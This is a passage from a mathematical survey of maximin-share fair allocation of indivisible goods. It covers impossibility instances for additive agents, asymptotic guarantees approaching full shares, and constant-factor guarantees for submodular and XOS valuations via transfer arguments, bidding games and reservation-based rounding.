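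The analysis is tight for this algorithm. In one example, three identical agents divide two goods worth 7/9 each, three worth 1/3 each, and many tiny goods worth 4/9 in total. Each agent's maximin share is 1, because the goods can be split into two bundles that each contain a large good and tiny goods worth 2/9, and a third that contains the three goods worth 1/3. The algorithm instead gives two of the agents only a large good each, worth exactly 7/9. The split above would give every agent a full share, so a different way of choosing bundles could do better.

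The first version of the paper, from late 2025, contained bugs. Huang and Zhou found them with help from the AI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Pro and corrected them. The current version comes with a formalization in the proof checker Lean. In November 2026, both Feige and Grinberg and *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (2026) still listed 7/9 as the best guarantee for every n. Because the best factor tends to 1 as n grows, a larger constant now remains to be proved for only finitely many values of n.

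## Additive valuations: where full shares fail, and why the loss vanishes as n grows

With additive valuations, no constant-factor guarantee can reach the full maximin share (MMS), because in some instances every allocation gives at least one agent less than her MMS. Each agent can partition the goods into bundles that she values at her MMS or more, but the allocation can use only one partition, and it may contain too few bundles that the other agents value at their own MMS or more.

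Such a conflict needs at least three agents whose valuations differ. If all agents but one have the same valuation, cut-and-choose still works. We divide the goods using an MMS partition for that shared valuation and let the remaining agent choose first.

Kurokawa and colleagues' first counterexample has three agents and twelve goods. Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021) point out in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* that the loss is only about one millionth of a share, and that better-chosen values for the goods raise it to about one thousandth. They found an instance with nine goods where every agent's share is 40 and the loss is 1/40 of a share.

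| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

Each agent can form three bundles worth exactly 40 to her, but the other two agents then want the same bundle:

- Agent 1 forms {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {g, h, i}. Agents 2 and 3 accept only {g, h, i}.
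- Agent 2 forms {a, d, g}, {b, e, h} and {c, f, i}. Agents 1 and 3 accept only {c, f, i}.
- Agent 3 forms {b, d}, {c, e, g} and {a, f, h, i}. Agents 1 and 2 accept only {b, d}.

No other partition can work. Give each good the highest value that any agent assigns to it. These nine values sum to 122, so if everyone received at least 40, each bundle would be worth between 40 and 42 on this scale. The only pair in that range is {b, d}, worth 42. If it is one of the bundles, the other two must be worth exactly 40 each, which forces agent 3's partition. If no bundle is a pair, every bundle has three goods. Good i must go with g and h or with c and f, and in each case the other six goods split in only one way, which gives agent 1's or agent 2's partition. Since all values are whole numbers, someone gets 39 or less. Feige and colleagues also proved, by solving a linear program for each of finitely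 many cases, that no instance with three agents and nine goods has a larger loss.

### Four agents and eleven goods

Ezra and Garbuz lowered the impossibility bound to 20/21 with two types of agents and two agents of each type.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 84 |
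| Type 2 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 84 |

Every share is 21. Type 1 agents can form {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i} and {j, k}. Type 2 agents value these bundles at 20, 20, 20 and 24, so both want {j, k}. Type 2 agents can form {a, e, k}, {b, h}, {c, f, i} and {d, g, j}. Type 1 agents value these at 20, 24, 20 and 20, so both type 1 agents want {b, h}.

Ezra and Garbuz checked all 4¹¹ allocations by computer, but a proof by hand is also possible. Suppose everyone gets at least 21. Then b and k go to different agents, because the other nine goods total at most 53 even at the higher of their two values, and three agents would need 63. Call d, f, g, h and i medium goods and a, c, e and j small goods. There are four cases, depending on who holds b and k. The first three are short:

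- Type 1 agents hold both. The type 2 agents need 42 of the 51 that the other nine goods are worth to them, which leaves goods they value at 9 or less. The holder of b needs 4 more and the holder of k needs 3 more. At type 2 values, the cheapest ways to provide this cost 6 (a and c, for example) and 5 (c or j), which is too much.
- Type 2 agents hold both. The type 1 agents need 42 of 49, which leaves goods they value at 7 or less. The holder of b needs 7 more and the holder of k needs 2 more. A single medium good would use up the whole 7, so both holders must rely on small goods. These total 8 at type 1 values, so at least one small good has to stay out. Without c or j, the rest are worth only 7 to type 2. Without a or e, the rest are worth 5, 5 and 1, which cannot be split into 7 and 2.
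- A type 2 agent holds b and a type 1 agent holds k. Apart from k, the goods of the two type 1 agents must be worth at least 24 to type 1 and at most 23 to type 2. Only f and g are worth more to type 1, by 1 each, while c and j are worth 2 less, so the type 1 agents have neither c nor j. Their goods other than k are then worth at most 25 to them. The holder of k needs 3 more, which a and e cannot provide, so she takes a medium good worth at least 7. That leaves at most 18 for the other type 1 agent.

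In the last case, a type 1 agent holds b and needs 4 more, and a type 2 agent holds k and needs 2 more. Let P be the other type 1 agent's bundle and Q the other type 2 agent's. P must contain at least two medium goods, because one medium good and all the small ones are worth at most 18. Q must contain at least one. If Q contains exactly one, that good must be d or f, and Q must also contain c, j and at least one of a and e. The holders of b and k then each need a medium good, and P is worth at most 17 + 1.

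If P and Q contain all five medium goods, the holders of b and k use up the small goods, except perhaps one worth 1. Q then falls short if it has only two medium goods (19 + 1). P can reach its required value with two only if it has d, f and the last small good, which leaves Q as {g, h, i}, worth only 20. Otherwise, P and Q have two medium goods each, and at least one of the holders relies on small goods. If neither P nor Q has both d and f, each is at least 4 short, so each includes c or j, and P also needs a or e. If one of them has both d and f, it still needs a small good, and the other is at least 7 short. In both cases, at most one good worth 1 is left for the holder who relies on small goods.

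Padding the instance does not extend this bound to five agents. Suppose we add a fifth agent of either type and a good worth 21 to everyone. We can give that good to an agent chosen so that at least three of the other four have the same type, and those four then have an MMS allocation. An instance with many agents fails only if the conflict arises no matter which agents are left with the difficult goods.

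### Conflict between every pair of agents

*On MMS allocations with few items* (Feige, 2026) gives a simple example of such a conflict with submodular valuations. There are n − 2 large goods, each worth a full share to everyone, and 2r small goods. Each agent splits the small goods into two halves in her own way. The only sets of small goods she accepts are her two halves and sets of more than r goods. Her MMS partition puts each large good in its own bundle and uses her two halves as the other two bundles.

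In any allocation, at least two agents get only small goods. Each needs at least r of the 2r small goods, so each gets exactly r, and the two bundles together contain all of them. Both agents can be satisfied only if they split the small goods in the same way, and no two agents do. Slightly more than log₂ n small goods provide enough different splits for n agents.

Additive valuations cannot single out one half so sharply, because swapping one good changes the value only a little. Ezra and Garbuz therefore make the agents' preferred sets differ in many elements. They take k = 8⌈log n⌉ and give each agent k labels out of 2k. The label sets come from an error-correcting code, a family of strings in which any two differ in many positions, so each agent has at least k/4 labels that any given other agent lacks.

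Each label j has two goods, Xⱼ and Yⱼ. There are also n high goods, including two special ones called P and Q, and k filler goods. All agents start from the same weights, which add up to nT with T = 68k³. The weights ensure that every agent can come close to her share only if each bundle has one high good and a total weight of exactly T. An agent's value for a good is three times its weight plus a small correction. The corrections that matter most are these:

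- Yⱼ is worth 1 more to her if j is one of her labels.
- Xⱼ is worth 1 less to her if j is not one of her labels.
- Q is worth k less to everyone.

An agent's MMS partition puts Q with the Y goods of her own labels, which make up for the missing k, and puts P with the X goods of those labels. In an actual allocation, different agents receive P and Q. The agent with Q needs nearly all the Y goods of her labels. Nearly all the matching X goods must then go in the bundle with P, because a bundle with any other high good has room only for a filler good or a matching X and Y. But the agent with P loses 1 for each X good outside her own labels. If everyone were within k/24 of her share, the agent with Q would have at most 5k/24 labels that the agent with P lacks, but the code guarantees at least k/4.

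Some agent therefore loses more than k/24 out of a share of 204k³. This gives αₙ ≤ 1 − Ω(1/log² n), so the fraction lost is at least a constant times 1/log² n. The best previous bound for general n, from Feige and colleagues, was 1 − 1/n⁴, where the loss shrinks far faster as n grows. With n = 65,536, the loss is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in the new construction, compared with 5 × 10⁻²⁰ under the older bound.

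### How many goods a failure needs

The construction uses n + 5k goods, so the number of goods beyond n is a multiple of log n. Feige proved that any counterexample needs at least on the order of log n extra goods. For large n, every instance with at most n + 0.93 log n goods has a full MMS allocation, even if the valuations are only monotone. For additive valuations, he raised the constant to 1.088.

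With n + c goods, at least n − c of an agent's MMS bundles contain a single good, so at least n − c goods satisfy her on their own. Feige uses this to match most agents with single goods. In the difficult case, the remaining c + d goods must satisfy d agents, where d is at most c, but we can choose which agents these are.

We take one candidate's partition of the pool into d bundles and sort the bundles from largest to smallest. If at least j candidates accept the j-th bundle for every j, we can hand out the bundles in that order and always find a new recipient. If no candidate's partition has this property, each partition contains a bundle that few candidates accept. The number of possible such bundles is only exponential in c, so every partition can fail only if n is at most about 2.1ᶜ. When c is smaller than 0.93 log n, n exceeds this bound, so at least one candidate's partition has the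 property.

The threshold for additive agents is therefore n + Θ(log n), meaning it exceeds n by an amount between two constant multiples of log n. The exact limit is 8 goods for three agents and 10 for four, so the instances with nine and eleven goods are as small as possible.

### Extra bundles and spare agents

All these losses tend to zero as n grows. In early November 2026, Feige and Grinberg conjectured that this must happen, meaning that αₙ tends to 1, but wrote that they had no strong beliefs either way. At the time, they could prove it only for easier versions of the problem.

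An easier version is a 1-out-of-d allocation, which gives each of the n agents at least the value she can secure by dividing the goods into d bundles, where d > n. This guarantee is called ordinal because it depends only on how agents rank bundles. Budish's mechanism uses d = n + 1, and nobody knows whether that is always possible with a fixed set of goods. Schwerdtfeger (2026) proved that it is for four agents in *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents*. For general n, successive papers reduced d from 2n − 2 to ⌊3n/2⌋ and then to 4⌈n/3⌉. Ezra and Garbuz reached n + O(√(n log n)), where O(·) means at most a constant times the expression, and Feige and Grinberg reached n + O(log² n).

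The proof of the last result uses ordered instances, in which all agents rank the goods alike. An agent who wants the good ranked r is then equally happy with any better one. We can therefore treat her bundle as a list of requests. All requests can be met with distinct goods as long as, for every ℓ, at most ℓ of them insist on one of the first ℓ goods. The argument has three steps:

1. Each agent divides the goods into d bundles worth 1 to her and requests a fraction 1/d of each bundle. Together, the n agents request a fraction n/d of every good.
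2. A rounding procedure based on linear programming gives nearly every agent one whole bundle without increasing the load on the first ℓ goods for any ℓ. It leaves out O(log² n) agents.
3. The allocated goods use at most about a fraction n/d of the first ℓ goods, for every ℓ. Because the goods are ranked, the unused ones are worth about d − n to each agent. Bag filling uses up less than 2 per agent, so this is enough for everyone left out if d − n is a large enough multiple of log² n.

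An ordinal guarantee does not imply a fraction of the usual share. If there are n goods worth 1 each, every agent's maximin share is 1 when the goods are divided into n bundles, but 0 when they are divided into n + 1.

The same rounding shows that n − O(log² n) of the n agents can receive their full maximin shares at once. Ezra and Garbuz also use a lottery to spread the risk of missing out. Each agent's expected value is at least her proportional share, and she gets her full maximin share with probability at least 1 − O((log n/n)^(1/3)).

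Another easier version allows spare agents. For every ε > 0 and ρ < 1, if n is large enough, Feige and Grinberg can choose n out of any (1 + ε)n agents and give each at least ρ times her share, still computed with n bundles. They first satisfy almost n agents. Then they repeatedly replace a small group of satisfied agents with a group of spare agents that is one larger and whose valuations are very similar. Agents with similar valuations conflict less, so the same goods can satisfy more of them.

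The spare-agent theorem implies the conjecture when there are at most (2 − ε)n goods. In that case, at least εn of each agent's MMS bundles contain a single good, so in an ordered instance any of the first εn goods satisfies any agent. We set these goods aside and use the theorem to serve n − εn agents from the rest. Each remaining agent takes one of the goods set aside.

### Repacking one agent's partition into another's

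Later in November, Feige and Grinberg proved the full conjecture, with no spare agents and no limit on the number of goods. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved the same theorem independently in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*. The two groups agreed to post their papers on the same day without seeing each other's proofs.

Feige and Grinberg fix a large whole number q and aim for a loss of order 1/q. They scale every share to 1 and first suppose that all goods are large, meaning that every agent values each good at 1/q or more. An MMS bundle worth 1 then contains at most q goods. They round each value down to one of about q log q levels, so an agent loses at most about 1/q of her share. Multiplying by q² turns all the rounded values into whole numbers no larger than q². For these rounded values, every agent can get her full share once n is large enough.

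Two goods have the same type if each agent values them equally, though that value may differ between agents. Suppose the number of types, t, stays fixed as n grows. Agents who agree on the value of every type form a class, and its members can all use the same MMS partition. The number of classes is bounded, so the largest class, U, contains at least a fixed fraction of the agents.

The new idea is a block-matching between the MMS partitions of two agents u and v. We group each agent's n bundles into blocks, then match each block of u with a block of v that has the same number of bundles and the same number of goods of each type. We can then repack the goods in u's block to form the bundles in v's matching block, without touching any other block.

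For example, suppose u values goods of type A at 3 and goods of type B at 2, while v values them at 5 and 1. With ten agents, ten A goods and fifteen B goods, u and v both have a share of 6. Agent u's partition has five bundles {A, A} and five bundles {B, B, B}, and v's has five bundles {A, B} and five bundles {A, B, B}. Agent v rejects {B, B, B}, and u rejects {A, B}. But one {A, A} and one {B, B, B} together contain the same goods as one {A, B} and one {A, B, B}, so the two partitions have a block-matching with two bundles per block.

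A single block with all n bundles always works, but repacking it would replace u's whole partition. Feige and Grinberg prove that each block needs at most D bundles, where D depends on t and q but not on n. They describe a bundle by its pattern, the number of goods it has of each type. A possible block is then a list of whole numbers that counts how many bundles of each pattern go in and how many come out. By Dickson's lemma, any set of such lists has finitely many minimal members, and every member is at least as large in each entry as some minimal one. The exchange of the two full partitions therefore contains a minimal block. When we remove it, the remaining bundles still balance, so we can repeat the step until no bundles are left. D is the size of the largest minimal block.

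Suppose there are only two classes, U and V, with V no larger than U, and let u and v be members of each. The allocation proceeds as follows:

1. Start with u's MMS partition. Repack one block after another into v's bundles and give these to members of V. Stop when the next block would produce more bundles than V still needs. Fewer than D members of V are then left.
2. Let these agents take bundles from u's remaining partition that they find acceptable. The remaining blocks could still be repacked into v's MMS bundles, so the remaining bundles are worth at least v's share to her on average. None is worth more than q³ to her, since it has at most q goods worth at most q² each. A bundle she rejects is worth at least 1 less than her share, because all values are whole numbers. At least a fraction 1/q³ of the remaining bundles must therefore be acceptable to keep the average up. At least n/2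 bundles remain, so there are enough if n ≥ 2q³D.
3. The members of U take the remaining bundles, all of which come from their own MMS partition.

If the example has seven agents like u and three like v, repacking one block satisfies two of the agents like v. The third takes an {A, A} bundle, worth 10 to her, and seven of u's bundles remain for the seven agents like u.

With more than two classes, several may need the same bundles of u for their blocks. Feige and Grinberg coordinate the classes with a linear program whose variables count how often to use each kind of repacking. The program cannot produce more bundles for a class than the class has members, and it must leave a fraction |U|/n of u's bundles of each pattern untouched. Using each block s times, where s is the fraction of all agents who belong to that block's class, gives a fractional solution that serves everyone outside U.

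A linear program has an optimal solution with at most as many non-zero variables as constraints, and the number of constraints here depends only on the numbers of patterns and classes. Rounding each variable down loses at most D agents per non-zero variable, so the number of agents left out stays bounded as n grows. For each agent left out, the untouched bundles include a fixed fraction of the bundles that agent accepts, which is more than enough when n is large. The members of U take what remains.

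In general, the number of types can grow with n, so the proof cuts the ranking of the goods into a bounded number of intervals. Most goods lie in long intervals, each of which looks uniform to at least half of the agents. The proof treats each long interval as one type and uses the short intervals between them as a buffer for the errors.

Small goods require two cases. Suppose the agents can all get close to their shares fractionally while leaving some fraction of the first ℓ goods unused for every ℓ. If the leftovers are worth more than a certain multiple of log² n, the rounding argument for ordinal guarantees works for every agent. If not, linear programming duality gives common prices for the goods, which imply that nearly all agents have almost all their value in the same top part of the ranking, where every good is large to most of them. The block argument then applies with some adjustments.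 Lin and colleagues divide the problem in the same way. OpenAI's models helped Feige and Grinberg with the proof, but had failed to find one without the pair's new ideas, such as the block-matching.

### How large n has to be

Feige and Grinberg give an explicit number of agents that is enough for a loss of at most δ, for any δ below 1/4:

n_δ = 2^(16 δ⁻² log²(8/δ))

Their theorem matches the 7/9 guarantee that holds for all n (a loss of 2/9) only once there are about 2^8,660 agents. In terms of n, the formula bounds the loss by a constant times log log n/√(log n). Lin and colleagues obtain a slower rate, of order (log log n/log n)^(1/8). The codes of Ezra and Garbuz force a loss of order 1/log² n, so for the loss to fall to δ, n has to grow at least exponentially in 1/√δ. For a loss of one part in a billion, n must be at least 2⁵⁰.

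The best bounds differ by the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Guarantee | Impossibility bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 | 39/40 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 20/21 |
| 5 or more | 7/9 | 1 − 1/n⁴ |
| n → ∞ | 1 − O(log log n/√(log n)) | 1 − Ω(1/log² n) |

The universal constant α is the infimum of all the αₙ and lies between 7/9 and 20/21. Feige and Grinberg's formula guarantees at least 20/21 once n reaches about 2^385,600, and α₄ is at most 20/21. So α is the smallest of the finitely many αₙ below that threshold. It could be α₄, which may be as low as 4/5. In the known instances with five or more agents, the loss is at most a tiny fraction of a share, but the proofs don't rule out a loss of 2/9 until n is extremely large.

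## Submodular and XOS valuations: constant guarantees by transferring bundles

When valuations are not additive, bag filling can leave most agents with almost nothing. Consider an XOS valuation from *Randomized and Deterministic Maximin-share Approximations for Fractionally Subadditive Valuations* (Akrami, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2023). There are 100 agents and 10,000 goods, arranged in 100 rows and 100 columns. Every agent values a bundle at 1/100 of the largest number of goods it contains from any one row. Each agent's maximin share is 1, and giving each agent one row would satisfy them all. Suppose instead that we fill bags column by column, giving each bag to an agent once it is worth 1/5. A bag reaches that value only when it holds 20 goods from the same row, and by then it contains 1,901 goods, about 19 from every row. Five agents take 9,505 goods, and the remaining 495 are together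 worth only 1/20 to each of the other 95 agents.

The additive proofs could rely on each agent valuing all the goods together at n or more, but here all 10,000 goods together are worth only 1. To prove guarantees for XOS and submodular valuations, researchers therefore start from an allocation of all the goods and check whether moving some of them to a dissatisfied agent would help. Ghodsi and colleagues used this method to prove the first constant guarantee for XOS valuations, 1/5.

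### What separate removals cost

Moving goods to one agent takes them from others, so the proof needs a bound on what the others lose. The earlier bound on separate removals, which follows from supporting prices, provides it.

Deletion-loss lemma. Let v be an XOS valuation, and let T₁, …, Tₖ be disjoint parts of a bundle S. Then

[v(S) − v(S \ T₁)] + … + [v(S) − v(S \ Tₖ)] ≤ v(S).

Each loss is at most the price of the goods removed, and these prices sum to at most v(S).

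In the earlier XOS example with values 2, 2 and 3, removing any one good from the full set lowers its value by 1, so the losses from the three separate removals sum to 3, exactly the value of the set. For the subadditive valuation with values 2, 3 and 5, each removal lowers the value by 2. These losses sum to 6, which exceeds the set's value of 5, so the lemma can fail outside the XOS class.

We compare allocations by the sum of the agents' values, counting each value only up to a cap c. Without a cap, the sum might be largest when one agent with high values holds everything. The capped valuation min{v(S), c} is still XOS. If v(S) is above c, we multiply the supporting prices for S by c/v(S), so that they sum to c and the prices in any part T of S sum to at most min{v(T), c}. The lemma therefore applies to capped values, and the losses from separately removing disjoint parts of an agent's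 bundle sum to at most c.

### One fifth of the share for XOS valuations

Theorem. Every instance with XOS valuations has a 1/5-MMS allocation.

Proof. By the singleton reduction, we can assume that every agent has a share of 1 and values each good at less than 1/5.

Each agent can split each of her n MMS bundles into two pieces worth at least 2/5 each, which gives 2n disjoint pieces. She moves goods from the bundle into a first piece until that piece is worth at least 2/5. The last good adds less than 1/5, so the first piece is worth less than 3/5, and by subadditivity the rest of the bundle is worth more than 2/5.

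Among all allocations, choose one, (A₁, …, Aₙ), with the largest capped total, which is the sum of min{vⱼ(Aⱼ), 2/5} over all agents j. Suppose that some agent i values her bundle at less than 1/5. For each of her 2n pieces, consider the transfer that gives her the whole piece and takes its goods from whoever holds them. We compare each of these transfers separately with the chosen allocation:

- Every transfer raises agent i's capped value from below 1/5 to 2/5. Her gains over the 2n transfers sum to more than 2n/5.
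- The pieces are disjoint, so they remove disjoint parts of any other agent's bundle. By the deletion-loss lemma, that agent's losses over all 2n transfers sum to at most 2/5. The losses of all n − 1 other agents sum to at most 2(n − 1)/5.

The gains exceed the losses, so at least one transfer raises the capped total. This contradicts the choice of the allocation. ∎

In the example with 100 rows, the allocation from bag filling is easy to improve. An agent without a bag could take half a row, worth 1/2 to her. The five agents with bags would lose at most 1/100 in total, because each has nearly as many goods from every other row.

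The constant 1/5 comes from two requirements on the target α and the cap c. The 2n transfers gain more than 2n(c − α) and can lose almost nc, so the argument works only if c ≥ 2α. Splitting a bundle into two pieces worth c each, with an overshoot of up to α, requires 2c + α ≤ 1. Together these give 5α ≤ 1, so α ≤ 1/5.

Transferring whole MMS bundles with a cap of 1 guarantees an improvement only while the recipient has less than 1/n, as Li and Sun point out. If she has value z, her gains over n transfers sum to n(1 − z), and the others may lose n − 1. Splitting the bundles into smaller pieces allows more transfers for the same total loss, but each transfer brings her less. If goods were so small that bundles split evenly, k pieces per bundle would give a target of (1/k)(1 − 1/k). This is 1/4 for two pieces and 2/9 for three, so two is the best choice.

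### Moving one good at a time

Under an XOS valuation, a single good may add nothing. For example, an agent who holds ten goods from one row of the grid gains nothing from one good in another row. Under a submodular valuation, if a whole bundle would help her, then at least one of its goods would help on its own. This is because, when we add the bundle's goods one by one, each adds at most what it would have added alone to her original bundle.

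Ghodsi and colleagues use this to guarantee 1/3 for submodular valuations. After the singleton reduction with α = 1/3, every good is worth less than 1/3. They take an allocation with the largest capped total, now with a cap of 2/3. Suppose agent i's bundle A is worth less than 1/3 to her. Adding any of her MMS bundles to A would raise its value by more than 2/3, so the gains from adding that bundle's goods to A separately also sum to more than 2/3. Over all n MMS bundles, these gains sum to more than 2n/3. The cap does not reduce them, since A and one more good are worth less than 2/3. By the deletion-loss lemma, the losses from removing each good separately from the other agents' bundles sum to at most 2(n − 1)/3. Moving at least one of these goods to agent i would therefore raise the capped total, which again contradicts the choice of allocation.

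Barman and Krishnamurthy obtained a guarantee of 1/10 for submodular valuations in parallel work, with a different analysis.

### The bidding game

The best guarantee for submodular valuations, 10/27, comes from a game that *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (2021) introduced. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) describes its simplest version. Each agent starts with a budget. When agents have equal claims, their budgets are equal, and we can set them to 1. There are as many rounds as goods. In each round, all agents bid, and the highest bidder pays her bid and picks one of the remaining goods. Money has no use outside the game.

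Suppose each agent has a strategy that secures a fraction α of her maximin share whatever the others do. If everyone plays such a strategy, the outcome is an α-MMS allocation. We can therefore prove a guarantee by studying one agent at a time against opponents with a combined budget of n − 1.

A simple strategy gives 1/3 for submodular valuations. We again assume that the agent's share is 1 and that each good is worth less than 1/3 to her. In each round, she finds the good that would add the most value to her bundle and bids 3/2 times that added value. If she wins, she takes that good. She stops bidding once her bundle is worth 1/3.

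She can always afford these bids, because while her bundle is worth less than 1/3, she has spent less than 1/2 and her next bid is less than 1/2. Suppose the game ends with her bundle A worth less than 1/3. Whenever another agent took a good, he paid at least 3/2 times what it would have added to her bundle at that time. By submodularity, the good would add no more than that to A, so he also paid at least 3/2 times what it would add to A. The others paid a total of at most n − 1, so the amounts that their goods would add to A sum to at most 2(n − 1)/3. By the transfer argument, however, these amounts sum to more than 2n/3. This is a contradiction, so her final bundle must be worth at least 1/3.

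Large goods keep this strategy from doing better, because it has to leave half the budget free in case the agent is just short of the target and the next good is worth almost 1/3. If no good were worth more than ε, the same calculation would give (1 − ε)/2. In 2023, Ben Uziahu and Feige designed strategies for this game that raised the guarantee to 10/27, about 0.370.

### Guarantees for the anyprice share

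The bidding game also suggests a stronger benchmark than the maximin share. An adversary sets non-negative prices on the goods that sum to 1, and the agent buys the best bundle she can afford with a budget of 1/n. Her anyprice share (APS) is the value she can secure in this way. *Approximating APS under Submodular and XOS valuations with Binary Marginals* (2023) writes it as

APSᵢ = min over prices p of [ max { vᵢ(S) : p(S) ≤ 1/n } ],

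where p(S) is the total price of the goods in S. The APS is always at least the maximin share, because the agent's n MMS bundles cost at most 1 altogether, so one of them costs at most 1/n.

The APS can also be strictly larger than the maximin share. Suppose there are two agents and six goods, and one agent has four favorite sets: {a, b, c}, {a, d, e}, {b, d, f} and {c, e, f}. She values a bundle at the largest number of goods it contains from any one of these sets, which is an XOS valuation. Any two favorite sets share a good, so she cannot put a complete set in both halves of a partition, and her maximin share is 2. But each good lies in exactly two of the sets, so if the prices of all the goods sum to 1, the prices of the four sets sum to 2. At least one set therefore costs no more than her budget of 1/2, so her APS is 3.

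A guarantee of α for the APS implies the same guarantee for the maximin share. The APS also extends naturally to agents with unequal claims, because each agent's budget can match their claim.

The bidding strategy for submodular valuations also guarantees 1/3 of the APS. Scale the agent's APS to 1, and suppose she ends with a bundle A worth less than 1/3. Price each good in proportion to what it would add to A. Some bundle worth at least 1 then costs at most 1/n, and its goods would together add more than 2/3 to A. By submodularity, the amounts these goods would add individually also sum to more than 2/3. Their sum is at most 1/n of the sum over all goods, which must therefore exceed 2n/3, as before. The singleton reduction still works, because if the adversary prices a good just above 1/n, no agent can buy it, so each agent must be able to afford a bundle worth her APS among the other goods.

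Li and Sun report a result of Feige and Grinberg that, for subadditive valuations, the APS is at most five times the maximin share. A constant-factor guarantee therefore exists for one benchmark exactly when it exists for the other, although the best constants may differ.

### Larger constants for XOS valuations

Seddighin and Seddighin raised the guarantee for XOS valuations from 1/5 to about 0.219. Akrami and colleagues then improved it to 3/13, about 0.231, by reducing the overshoot when a bundle is split. If the cap is 2α, every MMS bundle has to provide two pieces worth 2α each plus room for the overshoot, so 4α plus the overshoot can be at most 1.

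| Method | Overshoot | Cap | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out valuable single goods first | below 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Hand out valuable singles, pairs and triples first | below 1/13 | 6/13 | 3/13 |
| Treat the goods as divisible | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

To get the smaller overshoot, Akrami and colleagues first give an agent any pair or triple of goods that meets her target. Once no such sets remain, an MMS bundle contains at most two goods with supporting prices of 1/13 or more, since three would meet the target of 3/13. An agent can put these larger goods in the first piece and fill the rest of it with smaller ones. However, unlike removing a single good, removing a pair or triple can damage several of another agent's MMS bundles.

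The last row of the table gives the method's result without any overshoot. Akrami and colleagues turn the resulting fractional allocation into a lottery over allocations of whole goods, in which each agent's expected value is at least 1/4 of her share. With some changes, they also ensure that each agent gets at least 1/8 of her share in every outcome. They prove that in some instances no lottery can give every agent more than 3/4 of her share in expectation.

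Feige and Grinberg's next two improvements apply to the APS as well as the maximin share. In 2025 they obtained a guarantee of 4/17, about 0.235, for every n. In *On MMS, APS and XOS* (2026) they proved guarantees that exceed 11/40 = 0.275 for large enough n and approach about 0.277 as n grows.

Li and Sun show that a different way of scoring allocations gives 1/4 for whole goods without a lottery. In the capped total, the recipient's current value counts against every one of the 2n transfers. They replace it with a score that is zero for any agent below the target:

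| Value of the agent's bundle | up to 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Between these points, the score rises linearly. Suppose each share is 1, every good is worth less than 1/4, and some agent is below the target. She splits each MMS bundle into two pieces, the first worth t, where t is between 3/8 and 5/8. The other piece is worth at least 1 − t, and the scores at t and 1 − t sum to 1. The 2n possible transfers therefore raise her score by at least n in total.

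Li and Sun use the deletion-loss lemma to prove that each other agent's score falls by at most 1 in total over all the transfers. For example, an agent with a bundle worth 1/2 has a score of 1/2. Two separate removals that each reduce the bundle's value by 1/4 would each bring her score to zero, for a total loss of 1. The total gain of n again exceeds the total loss of at most n − 1, so some transfer raises the total score.

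### Reserving goods to reach 5/16

Li and Sun also proved the best guarantee for XOS valuations, which is 5/16 = 0.3125 for every n. They divide the goods fractionally and then round to whole goods. For additive valuations, a method of Shmoys and Tardos does the rounding so that each agent loses at most the value of one good. This loss is too large if one good can be worth almost 5/16. Li and Sun therefore let agents reserve a few whole goods before dividing the rest.

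Each agent has a list of possible choices. A choice has three parts:

- a set H of goods that she reserves, which may be empty;
- an auxiliary additive valuation w on other goods;
- a threshold τ, high enough that if her fractional share is worth more than τ under w, then H and her rounded goods together meet her target.

The reservation theorem gives a condition under which the agents' choices are compatible. Whenever the other agents' choices have disjoint reserved sets, agent i must have a choice that avoids their reserved goods and gives her a fractional value greater than τ plus the sum of the other agents' auxiliary values for the goods in H. If this holds for every agent, some allocation meets everyone's target.

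To prove the theorem, Li and Sun define the fractional shares using random multipliers. Each agent j has an independent multiplier Zⱼ, drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Her share of an unreserved good g is the probability that wⱼ(g)Zⱼ is larger than every other agent's product for g. For example, if two agents value a good at 2 and 1, their shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

With the exponential distribution, adding an agent raises the expected largest product by exactly the value of the share she receives. In the example, the expected largest product is 1 with only the second agent and 7/3 with both. The increase of 4/3 equals the first agent's share (2/3) times her value (2).

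Li and Sun pick the combination of choices that maximizes the sum of the expected largest products over all unreserved goods, minus the sum of all the thresholds. An agent's contribution to this total is her fractional value, minus her threshold, minus what her reservations take away from the others. If her contribution were zero or negative, she could raise the total by switching to the choice that the theorem's condition provides. The total is already at its maximum, so every contribution is positive and every agent's fractional value exceeds her threshold. After rounding, everyone meets their target. The transfer proofs also maximize a total and show that a dissatisfied agent could increase it, which is a contradiction.

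The proof must still show that XOS agents have suitable choices. After the singleton reduction, Li and Sun give away any pair of goods worth at least 5/16 to someone. Suppose r of the n agents remain. Each remaining agent assigns credits to her original MMS bundles: 1 if the bundle is intact, 1/2 if it has lost one good, and 0 if it has lost more. Each pair given away lowers her total credit by at most 1, so she still has at least r credits.

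Supporting prices, scaled to sum to 1 for each original MMS bundle, provide the additive values for the choices. An agent can reserve no goods and use auxiliary values that sum to 1, reserve one good and use values that sum to 2/3, or reserve three goods that alone meet her target. If a reserved good counts as 1/3, each agent demands at most 1, so the other r − 1 agents together demand at most r − 1. Agent i's bundles together have at least r credits, so at least one of them has more credit than the other agents demand from it. Li and Sun prove that she can find a suitable choice in that bundle.

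The constant is determined by the case where the bundle has lost one good to a pair and another agent has reserved a second good. The bundle's credit is 1/2 and the reserved good uses up 1/3, so the others' auxiliary values for the remaining goods sum to some L < 1/6. Let A be the total price of the remaining goods except the most expensive one. If the target is α, the good lost to the pair had a price below α. The reserved good and the most expensive remaining good have a combined price below α, because no remaining pair meets the target. Therefore A > 1 − 2α.

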